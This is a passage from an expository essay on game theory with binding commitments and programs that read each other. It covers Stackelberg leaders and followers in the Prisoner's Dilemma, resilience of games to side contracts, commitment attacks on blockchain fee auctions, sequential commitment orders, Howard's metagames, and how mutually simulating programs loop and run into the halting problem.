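2. If the leader defects, the follower chooses between (4, 0) and (1, 1). The follower prefers 1 to 0, so the region is {(1, 1)}.
3. At the start, the leader can take either branch, which gives (0, 4) and (1, 1). The leader can also use (1, 1) as a threat. The follower prefers (3, 3) to it, so (3, 3) joins the region.

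The region is {(3, 3), (0, 4), (1, 1)}, and the leader's best outcome in it is (3, 3). If the follower had no contract, the leader couldn't add (3, 3) in the last step, because the follower couldn't commit to it. The leader's best outcome would then be (1, 1).

Now let the leader act second, as Anna does when she publishes her rule before Ben acts.

1. If the follower has cooperated, the leader can choose (3, 3) or (4, 0), and both are in the region.
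2. If the follower has defected, the leader can choose (0, 4) or (1, 1), and again both are in the region.
3. At the start, the follower will cooperate only for more than the worst outcome the leader can impose after a defection, which gives the follower 1. So (3, 3) stays in the region and (4, 0) drops out. On the other branch, (0, 4) and (1, 1) both stay, because the leader can make cooperating worse than either by choosing (4, 0).

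The region and the leader's best outcome, (3, 3), are the same as before. The leader can't reach (4, 0) with either action order, because the follower can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting.

The model leaves out contracts that randomise and assumes that everyone can find the best contract, which may be unrealistic in larger games. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast algorithm for two contracts, but they show that the problem is intractable in general when the number of contracts is unlimited.

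The table compares these cases with those in which both farmers act at the same time. It covers only programs that are binding and don't randomise. A conditional program is one whose action can depend on the other player's program or action.

| Who may submit a conditional program | Order of submission | Who acts first | Ben gets | Anna gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nobody submits | Ben | 1 | 1 |
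| Only Ben | Ben submits, Anna decides on the day | Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Only Anna | Ben submits a constant program, then Anna submits | Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Only Anna | Anna submits, Ben decides on the day | Ben | 3 | 3 |
| Both | Anna, then Ben | Ben | 3 | 3 |
| Both | Ben, then Anna | Ben | 3 | 3 |
| Only Anna | Ben submits a constant program, then Anna submits | Both at once | 1 | 1 |
| Only Ben | Ben submits Copy, then Anna submits a constant program | Both at once | 3 | 3 |

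## What the first mover gains and where the advantage stops

Publishing Copy makes cooperation possible but doesn't give the leader a larger share than the follower. If neither program randomises, the leader can't get more than $3.

A leader does better if its program can randomize. The program below always defects against a defector, but cooperates with a cooperator only some of the time.

```
Extract(other):
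    if other(Extract) == Cooperate:
        with probability p: return Cooperate
        otherwise: return Defect
    else:
        return Defect
```

Extract predicts the follower's action in the same way as Copy, by running the follower's program on its own text. A follower who cooperates takes nothing and receives the leader's $3 with probability p, which is worth 3p on average. A follower who defects gets 1. Cooperating is therefore the better reply if 3p is more than 1. The leader receives $3 from a cooperating follower and also takes $1 whenever the coin makes Extract defect, which comes to

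3 + (1 − p) = 4 − p

So the leader wants p to be as low as possible while still above one third.

| Leader's program | Leader gets | Follower gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy (p = 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Extract with p = 0.5 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 5 |
| Extract with p = 0.34 | 3.66 | 1.02 | 4.68 |

With p = 0.34, the players together gain $2.68 over mutual defection, and the leader gets all but two cents of it. Compared with Copy, the leader is 66 cents better off and the follower is $1.98 worse off, so together they lose $1.32.

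As with Copy, the follower gains nothing by randomising. A program that cooperates with probability c earns the follower 1 + c(3p − 1) on average, which is highest at c = 1 whenever p is above one third.

The leader must flip the coin after the follower has submitted. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes committing to a mixture from randomising over commitments. Suppose the leader flips the coin first, then publishes Copy with probability 0.34 and AlwaysDefect with probability 0.66. The follower sees which program it is and replies accordingly, so the leader averages 0.34 × 3 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.68. In Conitzer's example, a leader gets 2 from committing to the best single action, 2.49 from committing to a 49–51 mixture of two actions, and at most 2 from randomising over which action to commit to.

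The leadership model of Babajanyan and colleagues gives the same formula without programs. The follower acts first, so the leader sees the action and neither has to simulate the other. However, the follower can discover a dishonest leader only from a long record of play, whereas anyone can read the value of p in the text of Extract.

Babajanyan and colleagues also found that the exploitative version can be more stable than the fair one if only reputation or the threat of punishment binds the leader. Once the follower has cooperated, a leader who promised to cooperate 34% of the time gains only 34 cents by cheating, compared with $1 in the fair version. The follower can also punish the leader cheaply, since a round of mutual defection costs the follower two cents and the leader $2.66.

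### How thin the follower's margin can be

When p is exactly 1/3, the follower gets $1 whether or not they cooperate, so their own payoff doesn't determine their choice. The leader gets about $3.67 if the follower cooperates and $1 if they don't.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that this is typical. They fix the follower's payoffs in a finite game and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, the leader has a single best commitment, and if that commitment involves randomising, the follower has another equally good reply that is worse for the leader. This happens in Extract because the leader keeps lowering p until the follower is about to switch, so at the best value of p the follower is indifferent between the two replies.

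The leader can back away from the edge, for example with p = 0.34, and lose less than a cent. But Bulinski and colleagues point out that a leader very close to the edge is still exposed to followers who make small mistakes or accept small losses.

Some followers would gladly give up two cents to cost the leader $2.66. Copy wins over all but the most spiteful followers, but Extract is less robust. A follower who counts each dollar the leader gets as a loss of w dollars values cooperation with Extract at 3p − w(4 − p) and defection at 1 − w. They cooperate only if

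p > (1 + 3w) / (3 + w)

If p is 0.34, the follower accepts only if w is below 0.0075, so a follower willing to pay one cent to deprive the leader of a dollar will refuse. If w is 0.1, p must be above 0.42, and the leader can get at most about $3.58. If w is 0.5, p must be above 0.71, and the leader can get at most about $3.29. A leader who wants more than $3 therefore has to estimate w, and an estimate that is too low can leave both players with $1.

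### The best outcome a leader can demand

The same reasoning works in other games. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* proves a general result for a leader who commits to a rule and a follower who replies to it.

1. For each choice the follower could make, find the leader's harshest response and note what the follower would get.
2. Take the highest of these payoffs and call it V. The follower can secure V however harshly the leader punishes.
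3. Among all outcomes that give the follower at least V, the leader picks their own favourite.

In symbols, where f is the follower's choice and l is the leader's,

V = max over f of ( min over l of u_F(l, f) )

The leader brings about the chosen outcome by playing their part in it if the follower does, and responding as harshly as possible if the follower does anything else. The follower can't get more than V by disobeying.

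In the Prisoner's Dilemma, V is the payoff of 1 that a follower can secure by defecting. Without randomisation, the leader's best outcome that gives the follower at least V is mutual cooperation. If the leader can randomise, it can also achieve averages of outcomes. The best of these gives the leader 3⅔ and the follower exactly 1, which is the limiting case of Extract.

A leader who commits to a rule never does worse than one who commits to a fixed action, and may do much better. In the paper's example, each player picks a number between −1 and 1. The leader receives their own number minus the follower's, and the follower receives the sum. Against any fixed number, the follower picks 1, so the leader does best by also picking 1, which yields 0. But the leader can instead announce that they will pick 1 if the follower picks −1, and will otherwise pick −1. If the follower obeys, the leader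 gets 2 and the follower gets 0. But the follower can also get 0 by picking 1, which leaves the leader with −2. Here too the leader would be wise to demand slightly less, for instance −0.99, so that the follower gets 0.01 more by obeying.

*Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) uses an approach from control engineering in which the leader starts with the pair of decisions they would most like to see, then looks for a rule that makes the follower choose their part of that pair. Such a rule may not exist. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader would most like to defect while the follower cooperates, and no rule can bring that about.

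When the decisions are quantities, such as an amount of electricity, the punishment can depend on the size of the deviation. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) studies hierarchies of three players in which the leader's rule is a straight-line formula, so the leader's decision shifts in proportion to a follower's deviation. Several formulas may lead to the same outcome and differ only in what happens after a deviation. The leader can then choose between them by comparing how much a deviation would hurt the followers and how much it would hurt the leader.

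In some games the leader needs no conditional rule. Suppose two players are dividing 100 units, and each player's program claims a whole number of them. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise both get nothing. The leader publishes a program that always claims 99. The follower gets 1 by claiming 1 and nothing by claiming more, so it claims 1 and the leader gets 99.

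A constant program is enough here because the best reply to a large claim is to claim only what is left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a fixed action is to defect, so the leader has to publish a conditional program. The general result would allow the leader to claim all 100, since V is 0. But the follower would then get nothing whatever they claimed, and would have no reason to choose the one claim compatible with the leader's. The leader gives up one unit so that the follower has a reason to choose a compatible claim.

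If the players had submitted at the same time, any pair of claims that adds up to 100 would have been a Nash equilibrium, including an even split. Publishing first lets the leader select the equilibrium that suits them, so the players would swap payoffs if they swapped places. The follower might threaten to refuse a single unit, but carrying out the threat would lose them that unit. To make the threat credible, they would have to publish it before the leader's program, which would make them the leader.

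### When going first hurts

These examples suggest that a player should always want to go first. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach argue that being able to deploy a contract first never hurts a player, because they can deploy an empty contract, which commits them to nothing.

That is right for their model, in which contracts only remove options and the players still play the game afterwards. A player who has deployed an empty contract can still act later. In the standard program game, submitting a program is a player's only decision. The argument also compares having the first contract with having no contract, so it doesn't show that having the first contract is better than having the second.

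In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins $1 from the other if the coins match and loses $1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher is the leader and publishes a program that always shows heads. The follower reads it, submits a program that always shows tails, and wins $1. A more complicated program doesn't help if the follower can still work out its action. For example, if the leader's program shows heads when the millionth digit of π is even and tails otherwise, the follower can look up the digit and submit a program that shows the opposite side.

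Private randomisation removes the leader's disadvantage. If the leader's program flips a fair coin when the computer runs it, the follower wins only half the time, even after reading every line. The leader's average payoff is 0, the same as when both players choose at once. This is an instance of the minimax theorem. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) introduces the theorem by inviting the reader to go first in rock-paper-scissors. Nobody would accept if they had to name a fixed choice, but a player who can commit to a suitable random strategy loses nothing by going first. Conitzer notes that in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best random strategy to commit to is the one that guarantees the highest average payoff against the worst possible reply.

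The coin has to be unpredictable. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) measures how much a player loses with a poor one in matching pennies played over many rounds. A player who uses a full random bit in every round is safe. If the strategy contains only 90% of that randomness, an opponent who knows it can win at least ten cents a round on average by working out the player's more likely move and replying to it. If a program takes its "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value printed in its own text, the follower can predict them all.

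Randomisation can also replace the missing empty contract in other games. A leader can publish the mixed strategy they would play in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower's equilibrium reply is still a best reply to it, so the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff, provided the follower doesn't break ties against them.

A leader's program can avoid losing on average at matching pennies without flipping coins. The matcher could publish Copy, which runs the follower's program on Copy and shows the same side. A follower whose program doesn't randomise loses every time, even though they read the leader's program first. Their best reply is to flip a coin, which brings the average back to 0. So publishing first hurts the leader only when the follower can predict the program's action and the program can't adjust it in response.

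This escape depends on Copy being able to run the follower's program to the end. Suppose Copy has a time limit and shows heads when time runs out, while the follower's program may run for longer. The follower can then submit a program that simulates Copy until Copy times out and shows heads, and then shows tails. In this case the player with more computing time wins, and which program can simulate the other matters as much as which was submitted first.

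### Games that binding commitments leave unchanged

The designer of an auction or a trading system may not want any player to gain by committing first. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg k-resilient if the equilibrium payoffs stay the same as without contracts, whichever k players have contracts and whatever order they deploy them in. The game is fully resilient if this holds when every player has a contract.

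The game of the two farmers isn't resilient, since contracts raise both payoffs from 1 to 3. Contracts help both players there, but they can also hurt a player, as in an example from Landis and Schwartzbach. One player decides whether to give a coin to another, who then decides whether to start a nuclear war. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because nobody would destroy the world over it. If the other player can first deploy a contract that starts the war automatically unless they receive the coin, the owner hands it over.

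Checking a two-player game for resilience is easy if both players can see all earlier moves. One runs the algorithm for the inducible region twice, once with each player as the leader, and compares the results with the ordinary equilibrium. With three or more players, some of whom can't see all earlier moves, the problem is NP-hard even for a single contract, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. With an unlimited number of players it is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. A game that is resilient when k players have contracts is also resilient when fewer do, so those smaller cases don't need separate checks.

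Landis and Schwartzbach apply the test to two systems for selling goods between strangers. Both hold the buyer's money until the sale is complete. Both work as intended if nobody has a contract of their own, but only one is resilient.

The system that fails is for selling digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, and each side pays a deposit. The seller then sends a file, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. In a dispute, the system checks the file against the fingerprint, and whoever was in the wrong loses their deposit. Suppose the buyer values the file at $100, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20. In an honest sale, the buyer comes out $40 ahead.

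Now the seller moves first by deploying a contract that will send the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who obeys gets the right file but loses the deposit, and gains $100 − $60 − $20 = $20. A buyer who refuses gets the wrong file, disputes it, recovers their money and gains nothing. So the buyer obeys and disputes a delivery they know is correct.

The seller gains no money from the attack, since an honest sale also brings in $60. Landis and Schwartzbach count it as an attack because they assume that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to harm others. A deposit of more than $40 would stop this version, but in the full system the seller can also send garbage, and then the threat works with a deposit of any size.

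In the resilient system, a third party settles disputes and is sometimes wrong. A seller who forced the buyer to dispute an honest delivery could therefore lose the case. That risk makes the attack worse for the seller than an ordinary sale, so the seller has no reason to try it.

### A leader in an auction for block space

In the next case, the leader does make money. Blockchain users bid for space in the next block of transactions, and the highest bidders get it. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) consider three bidders and two places. Suppose a place is worth $6 to Xavier, $8 to Yasmin and $10 to Zoe, and everyone knows this. Normally Yasmin and Zoe each bid just over $6, which Xavier won't match.

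Zoe now publishes a contract first. If the other two each commit to bidding one tiny unit of currency, she will bid two units. Otherwise she will bid just over $6 as usual. If they agree, Zoe is certain to get a place and each of the others has an even chance of getting the remaining one.

| | Gain in the normal auction | Gain under Zoe's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 0 | 3 |
| Yasmin | 2 | 4 |
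| Zoe | 4 | 10 |
| Auctioneer's revenue | 12 | almost 0 |

Yasmin would rather have a 50% chance of a free place than pay $6 for a guaranteed one, so she agrees, as does Xavier, and only the auctioneer loses. She would refuse if a place were worth more than $12 to her.

With these values, any of the three could have led. Even Xavier could threaten to bid just over $8 for a place he values at $6. Carrying out the threat would lose him money, but his contract would do it anyway, so the others give in and he never has to pay. Whoever publishes first gets the guaranteed place and leaves the other two to draw lots.

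In larger auctions, a single bidder who values a place far more than the others do would refuse to join. The leader can persuade such bidders to join by promising them guaranteed places as well. Landis and Schwartzbach calculate that in large auctions, the conditions for the attack almost always hold if values are spread evenly over a range and there are up to 53% more bidders than places. The calculation covers ordinary first-price auctions and the fee system of the Ethereum blockchain.

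*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) found that bidders can block the scheme by committing not to take part, but only if they deploy their contracts before the attacker does.

These results describe what rational players would do if they had such contracts, and none of these papers reports an observed attack. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) describe a similar scheme for currency exchanges. The first seller in a line commits to undercutting any later seller who doesn't commit to an even higher price, and can then charge the buyer the full value of the service. They judged that the scheme wasn't yet feasible, partly because most blockchains offer programmers too limited a set of instructions.

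### Commitments in a prescribed order

In all these cases the leader does well because they know everyone's payoffs when they choose their commitment. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) instead has a mediator who sets the order in which players can commit, without knowing anyone's payoffs. The game is represented as a tree. Before play begins, the mediator goes through the decision points one at a time and asks the player who would act there whether they want to commit to a move. The player may decline but can't take back a commitment, and everyone sees the commitments made so far.

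The commitments are unconditional. A player can promise a particular move at a particular point in the tree, but can't make the promise depend on other players' promises. This makes these commitments much weaker than programs that read each other.

The mediator wants the outcome to be efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for everyone. With two players, a depth-first order achieves this whatever the payoffs. In this order, the mediator asks about each decision point only after asking about all the points that could follow it, and finishes one branch before starting the next.

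The paper's first example has the same payoffs as the farmers' game. In a depth-first order, the mediator could put these questions:

1. Anna, will you commit to a move for the case that Ben has helped you? She commits to helping.
2. Anna, will you commit to a move for the case that he has stayed at home? She commits to staying at home.
3. Ben, will you commit to a move? He compares 3 for helping with 1 for staying at home, and commits to helping.

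Anna makes the first promise because she can foresee how Ben will answer the last question.

The order works because the players have settled everything below a decision point by the time the mediator reaches it, so each possible move there leads to one known outcome. Suppose the process led to a result that was worse for both players than some other outcome available directly at the start of the tree. The player who moves there commits last and would accept nothing worse for themselves. The other player could make the same commitments that would have led to the bad result, and the last player would choose the better outcome instead. Both therefore get at least what it offers. Arieli and colleagues extend this argument to the whole tree by dividing it into smaller and smaller parts.

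Other orders can fail. In another of the paper's examples, Ben again moves first and Anna second, with these payoffs (Ben's first).

| | Anna goes left | Anna goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben goes left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Ben goes right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the mediator asks Ben first, he commits to going right and both get 2, although both would prefer to get 3 each. He avoids going left because Anna would then go left too and leave him with 1. In a depth-first order, Anna commits first and promises to go left whatever Ben does. He then has to choose between 1 and 0, so he gets 1 and she gets 4. This outcome is efficient, since no other is better for both, but Ben gets less than the 2 he would have got by committing first. The guarantee of efficiency doesn't protect either player from exploitation.

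A game may also have several depth-first orders, and the choice between them can decide who benefits. In one of the paper's games, two players each have a branch where they can create or destroy a good outcome. Whoever commits first destroys the outcome on their own branch, so the other player has to keep the remaining one. The first to commit gets 2 and the other gets 1.

Arieli and colleagues construct a four-player tree for which every order leads to an inefficient outcome under some payoffs. They leave the three-player case open.

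A smaller example shows what goes wrong. The third player commits first, and chooses an outcome that gives everyone 1 over one that gives everyone 3. The reason is that the fourth player can then bring about an outcome that is good for the other three players but in which the third player loses 3. The third player's only defence is to threaten an outcome that is bad for both the third and fourth players. The threat works only if the first player would choose that outcome, which gives the first player 2. The first player would choose it over 1 but not over 3, so the third player gives up the outcome that gives everyone 3 to keep the threat credible. The fourth player backs down, and everyone gets 1.

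## Why simultaneous submission removes the reward and creates an infinite loop

When both players submit at the same time, their programs can still read each other, but each player chooses without having seen the other's program. A player who expects the other to cooperate would then do better to submit AlwaysDefect than Copy. That alone would make cooperation break down. In addition, if both players submit Copy, neither program ever finishes.

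### Why the copier would rather defect

Suppose Player 1 submits Copy and Player 2 submits AlwaysCooperate, the pair that gave each player $3 under sequential submission. Player 2 still has no reason to switch, because no program can get more than $3 against Copy. But Player 1 would gain by switching to AlwaysDefect, which gets $4 against AlwaysCooperate instead of $3. The pair is therefore not a program equilibrium, even though both programs finish almost immediately.

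A leader could also replace Copy with AlwaysDefect before publishing, but the follower would read the new program and defect. These are Player 1's payoffs in the two cases.

| | Player 1 submits Copy | Player 1 submits AlwaysDefect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 reads the program, then replies** | 3 | 1 |
| **Player 2 has already settled on AlwaysCooperate** | 3 | 4 |

Copy itself works exactly as before, but Player 2 can't tell whether Player 1 has submitted it, and so can't count on the reward.

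Preventing the loop doesn't solve this problem. Suppose only Player 1 may submit Copy, so that two copying programs never meet. If there is any chance that Player 2 will submit AlwaysCooperate, Player 1's best program is AlwaysDefect. It gets $1 more than Copy would against AlwaysCooperate and the same amount against AlwaysDefect, and it always gets $1 more than AlwaysCooperate would. But if Player 1 is certain to submit AlwaysDefect, Player 2 will submit it too. So in every equilibrium, Player 2 defects and both players get $1.

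### One level of conditional strategies and two

In Nigel Howard's metagames, a player chooses a rule for responding to the other player's choice instead of choosing an action. In the simplest version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 2 picks an action and Player 1 picks one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, or do the opposite. Anna has the same four plans in the farmers' game, with the same payoffs, but in the metagame neither player sees the other's choice before making their own.

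If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 does best by always defecting or by doing the opposite of Player 2's move. Both rules give Player 1 a payoff of 4, but Player 2 would rather defect against either one. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by always defecting or by imitating. Player 1 can't always imitate in equilibrium, because Player 2 would then cooperate and Player 1 would want to switch. Player 1 could imitate with a probability of up to one third and otherwise always defect, but Player 2 would still defect and both would still get 1.

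One level of conditional strategies therefore isn't enough. Imitating a cooperator costs Player 1 $1, just as submitting Copy does, and Player 2 can't offset that loss because they can only choose an action.

At the second level, Player 2 also chooses a rule, which gives a response to each of Player 1's four rules. There are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. One of them cooperates if Player 1 imitates and defects otherwise. If Player 2 uses it, Player 1's options are as follows.

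- Imitate: Player 2 cooperates, so Player 1 does too and gets 3.
- Always cooperate: Player 2 defects, and Player 1 gets 0.
- Always defect: Player 2 defects, and Player 1 gets 1.
- Do the opposite: Player 2 defects, so Player 1 cooperates and gets 0.

Player 1's best choice is to imitate. Against an imitator, Player 2 gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Player 2 has no reason to change either. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

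Of the 4 × 16 = 64 pairs of rules, two others are equilibria. In one, Player 2 also cooperates with a player who always cooperates, and both players still get 3. In the other, both players always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperation remains an equilibrium at every higher level. The encyclopedia calls this game the third level because it counts the ordinary game as the first.

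The cooperative pair has a direct counterpart in programs. Player 1 submits Copy, and Player 2 submits the cautious program that a follower might use in case the leader has cheated:

```
CheckCopy(other):
    if other is the text of Copy:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Copy runs CheckCopy on the text of Copy, gets Cooperate, and cooperates. CheckCopy recognises Copy's text and cooperates too. If Player 1 submits any other program, CheckCopy defects and Player 1 gets at most 1. Player 2 can't get more than 3 against Copy. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, even with simultaneous submission. Although each program inspects the other, they don't loop, because CheckCopy reads Copy's text without running it.

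Under simultaneous submission, the players have to take different roles without knowing what the other has chosen. If both submit CheckCopy, neither program finds the text it checks for, and both players get 1. If both submit Copy, the programs loop forever. Under sequential submission, the follower can read the leader's program and submit one that takes the other role.

Metagames had critics before anyone applied them to programs. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that they don't resolve the paradox that both players do better if both act irrationally. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, described his own solution as "descriptive, not normative". He had shown that cooperation is an equilibrium, but he wasn't advising anyone to cooperate. That reading seems right, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium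 of the same game, and players can't tell from the theory which one to expect.

### How two copying programs run forever

Suppose both players submit Copy. The computer starts Player 1's program and gives it the text of Player 2's.

```
Player 1's Copy runs Player 2's Copy
    Player 2's Copy runs Player 1's Copy
        Player 1's Copy runs Player 2's Copy
            Player 2's Copy runs Player 1's Copy
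                ...
```

Each call needs a result from the next call before it can return anything, and there is no last call. Oesterheld told Filan that such programs "just run in circles". On a real computer, each unfinished call takes up memory, so the machine would eventually run out.

The computer also has to run Player 2's program, which gets stuck in an infinite loop in the same way. Each program loops independently of the other, so it makes no difference which one the computer starts first or how fast the computer is.

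*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, an essay on programs that predict each other, distinguishes four relationships between two decisions, A and B: neither depends on the other, A depends on B, B depends on A, or each depends on the other. Traditional game theory covers the first three with its simultaneous and sequential games. Two Copies are an example of the fourth, which arises here because the players submit simultaneously. A follower who had read Copy would have submitted something else.

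### Loops with consistent answers and loops without

Each Copy is supposed to do what the other does. Ignoring how the programs run, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet this requirement. If the programs could randomise, any probability of cooperating would meet it, as long as it was the same for both.

Running the programs doesn't produce any of these answers. Copy contains no instruction to look for a consistent pair of actions or to choose the best one if there are several. It can only try to compute what the other program returns. The players may both see that mutual cooperation is consistent and better for them, but they can't change the programs they have already submitted.

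Now consider a program that does the opposite of what the other one does.

```
Opposite(other):
    if other(Opposite) == Cooperate:
        return Defect
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

Two people could each do the opposite of the other if one cooperated and the other defected, but two copies of Opposite can't. They have the same text and receive the same input, so without randomness they must return the same action. Copy and Opposite, which follow Nigel Howard's incompatible pair of rules, also have no consistent answer.

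The calls in all these pairs keep going deeper, whether there are two consistent answers or none, so you can't tell the two kinds of loop apart by watching them run.

Randomising can give an answer where there was none. If both programs cooperate with probability one half, each does the opposite of the other in terms of probabilities, since reversing a fair coin flip gives another fair coin flip. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. *In Strategic Time* notes that it handles contradictory loops by randomising. For two Copies, the oracle would have to pick one of several consistent answers. Filan remarked that copying could work with such an oracle, "depending on the reflective oracle".

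### What the halting problem adds

A programmer can tell from the two lines of code that two Copies never finish, but no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this result about the halting problem in 1936. It limits what a player can do to repair Copy by adding a check that detects endless loops before they start. Such a check can catch some loops, but no check can catch all of them without ever raising a false alarm or running forever itself.

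A closely related argument rules out perfect prediction. Suppose someone had written a program, Predict, that always stops and correctly reports what one program does against another, provided that the program stops. Then a player could submit this:

```
Contrary(other):
    if Predict(other, Contrary) == Cooperate:
        return Defect
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

Contrary always stops, because Predict does. But when Contrary plays a copy of itself, it does the opposite of whatever Predict reports. Predict is therefore wrong about a program that stops, so a program like Predict can't exist. Contrary is the same as Opposite, except that it predicts what the other program will do instead of running it. This removes the endless loop, but the contradiction remains, now as a mistake in Predict's output.

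There is also no general method for finding the best reply. Suppose Player 2's program cooperates only if Player 1's text contains the complete record of a certain computation, which is easy to check. If the computation finishes, Player 1's best reply is a program that includes the record and defects, which gets 4. If the computation never finishes, no such record exists, and Player 1 can get at most 1. A method for finding the best reply to every program of this kind would solve the halting problem, because it would reveal which computations finish.

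A best reply exists in that example, but *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that in many repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

Programs can still predict each other in ordinary cases. A program can recognise an exact copy by comparing texts, run the other program for a limited time, or defect if it can't predict the other's move. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found that two players who use algorithms known to both can act rationally if they stick to a natural class of solvable games and to opponents whose algorithms are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium.

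Another way to avoid the problem is to test for something easier. Cooper and colleagues needed to know whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers. Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to questions about what programs do, shows that no program can determine this in every case. Their programs instead check whether the other program reads its random numbers. This sometimes flags a program that reads the numbers without using them. The check happens while the other program runs, so it gives an answer whenever that program finishes.

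### The game with three programs

Now suppose both players choose simultaneously from AlwaysCooperate, AlwaysDefect and Copy. The game needs a rule for what happens when both choose Copy.

| | AlwaysCooperate | AlwaysDefect | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlwaysCooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **AlwaysDefect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Copy** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | depends on the rule |

If an unfinished program counts as defecting, the last cell is 1, 1. AlwaysDefect then weakly dominates Copy: it gets $1 more against AlwaysCooperate and the same against AlwaysDefect and Copy. Without Copy, the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players defect.

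Eliminating a weakly dominated program can remove equilibria, so this doesn't yet prove that every equilibrium ends in defection. The following argument covers all equilibria, including those in which players randomise.

1. Suppose Player 2 submits AlwaysCooperate with some positive probability. Then AlwaysDefect is strictly better than Copy for Player 1, who never submits Copy.
2. If Player 1 never submits Copy, Player 2 always gets $1 more from AlwaysDefect than from AlwaysCooperate. Player 2 therefore never submits AlwaysCooperate, which contradicts step 1.
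3. The same argument applies with the players swapped. Neither ever submits AlwaysCooperate, and all combinations of the other two programs end in mutual defection.

Copy can still appear in these equilibria, but neither player can submit it with probability above one third. Otherwise the other player would get more than 1 on average by submitting AlwaysCooperate.

Two Copies are therefore not an equilibrium under this rule, because each player gets 1 and could get 3 by switching to AlwaysCooperate. But if Player 2 makes that switch, Player 1 will want to replace Copy with AlwaysDefect, and then Player 2 will want to defect as well. Escaping the loop leaves the players with the problem of lost commitment.

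If an unfinished program counts as cooperating, the last cell is 3, 3, and two Copies are an equilibrium. A player who switches to AlwaysCooperate still gets $3, and one who switches to AlwaysDefect gets $1. Two AlwaysDefects are also an equilibrium, so the rule makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. However, eliminating weakly dominated programs now leaves only Copy. Copy is never worse than AlwaysCooperate and earns $1 more against AlwaysDefect. Once AlwaysCooperate is eliminated, Copy is never worse than AlwaysDefect and earns $2 more against another Copy.

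In general, two Copies are an equilibrium only if the loop pays each player at least 3, because either could get that much by switching to AlwaysCooperate. Suppose the computer flips a fair coin for each unfinished program. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2. That isn't enough to make two Copies an equilibrium, but it creates a mixed one in which both players submit each of the three programs with probability one third. Against an opponent who does this, every program averages 2:

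- AlwaysCooperate gets (3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 2.
- AlwaysDefect gets (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.
- Copy gets (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2.

The players do better than with mutual defection, although neither program in a loop ever returned an action.

### Choosing a non-halting rule

Counting endless loops as cooperation would let Copy cooperate with itself, but in a game with more programs it would expose other players to exploitation. For example, a player could submit a program that runs its opponent against AlwaysCooperate and copies the result. This program doesn't loop when it meets its own copy, because AlwaysCooperate doesn't run any other program. But an opponent could submit a program that runs forever when it meets AlwaysCooperate and defects against everyone else. The first program would never finish its test, the rule would count it as cooperating, and the opponent would get 4. If unfinished programs counted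 as defecting, the opponent would get only 1. This may be why Oesterheld gives defection as his example of a default.

A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* suggests treating endless runs as undefined behaviour, so that the computer may output either action. Unlike a fair coin flip, this rule gives players no known odds from which to calculate their average payoffs.

Penalties discourage programs that might loop. In one version, Tennenholtz assumes that a player whose program is faulty gets a worse payoff than any in the base game, while everyone else gets a better one. But penalties don't make cooperation easier. In the three-program game, if each player lost $10 whenever two Copies met, Copy would be even less attractive than AlwaysDefect, and every equilibrium would still end in mutual defection.

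Other rules prevent loops from arising. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, and says that in any other language each program should be required to reach an action whatever the other programs are. Copy fails that requirement because, although it contains no loop, it can start one by running a program that runs it. To guarantee an answer, a language therefore has to restrict running other programs as well as repeating instructions. Tennenholtz's cooperative program avoids this problem because it only compares texts.

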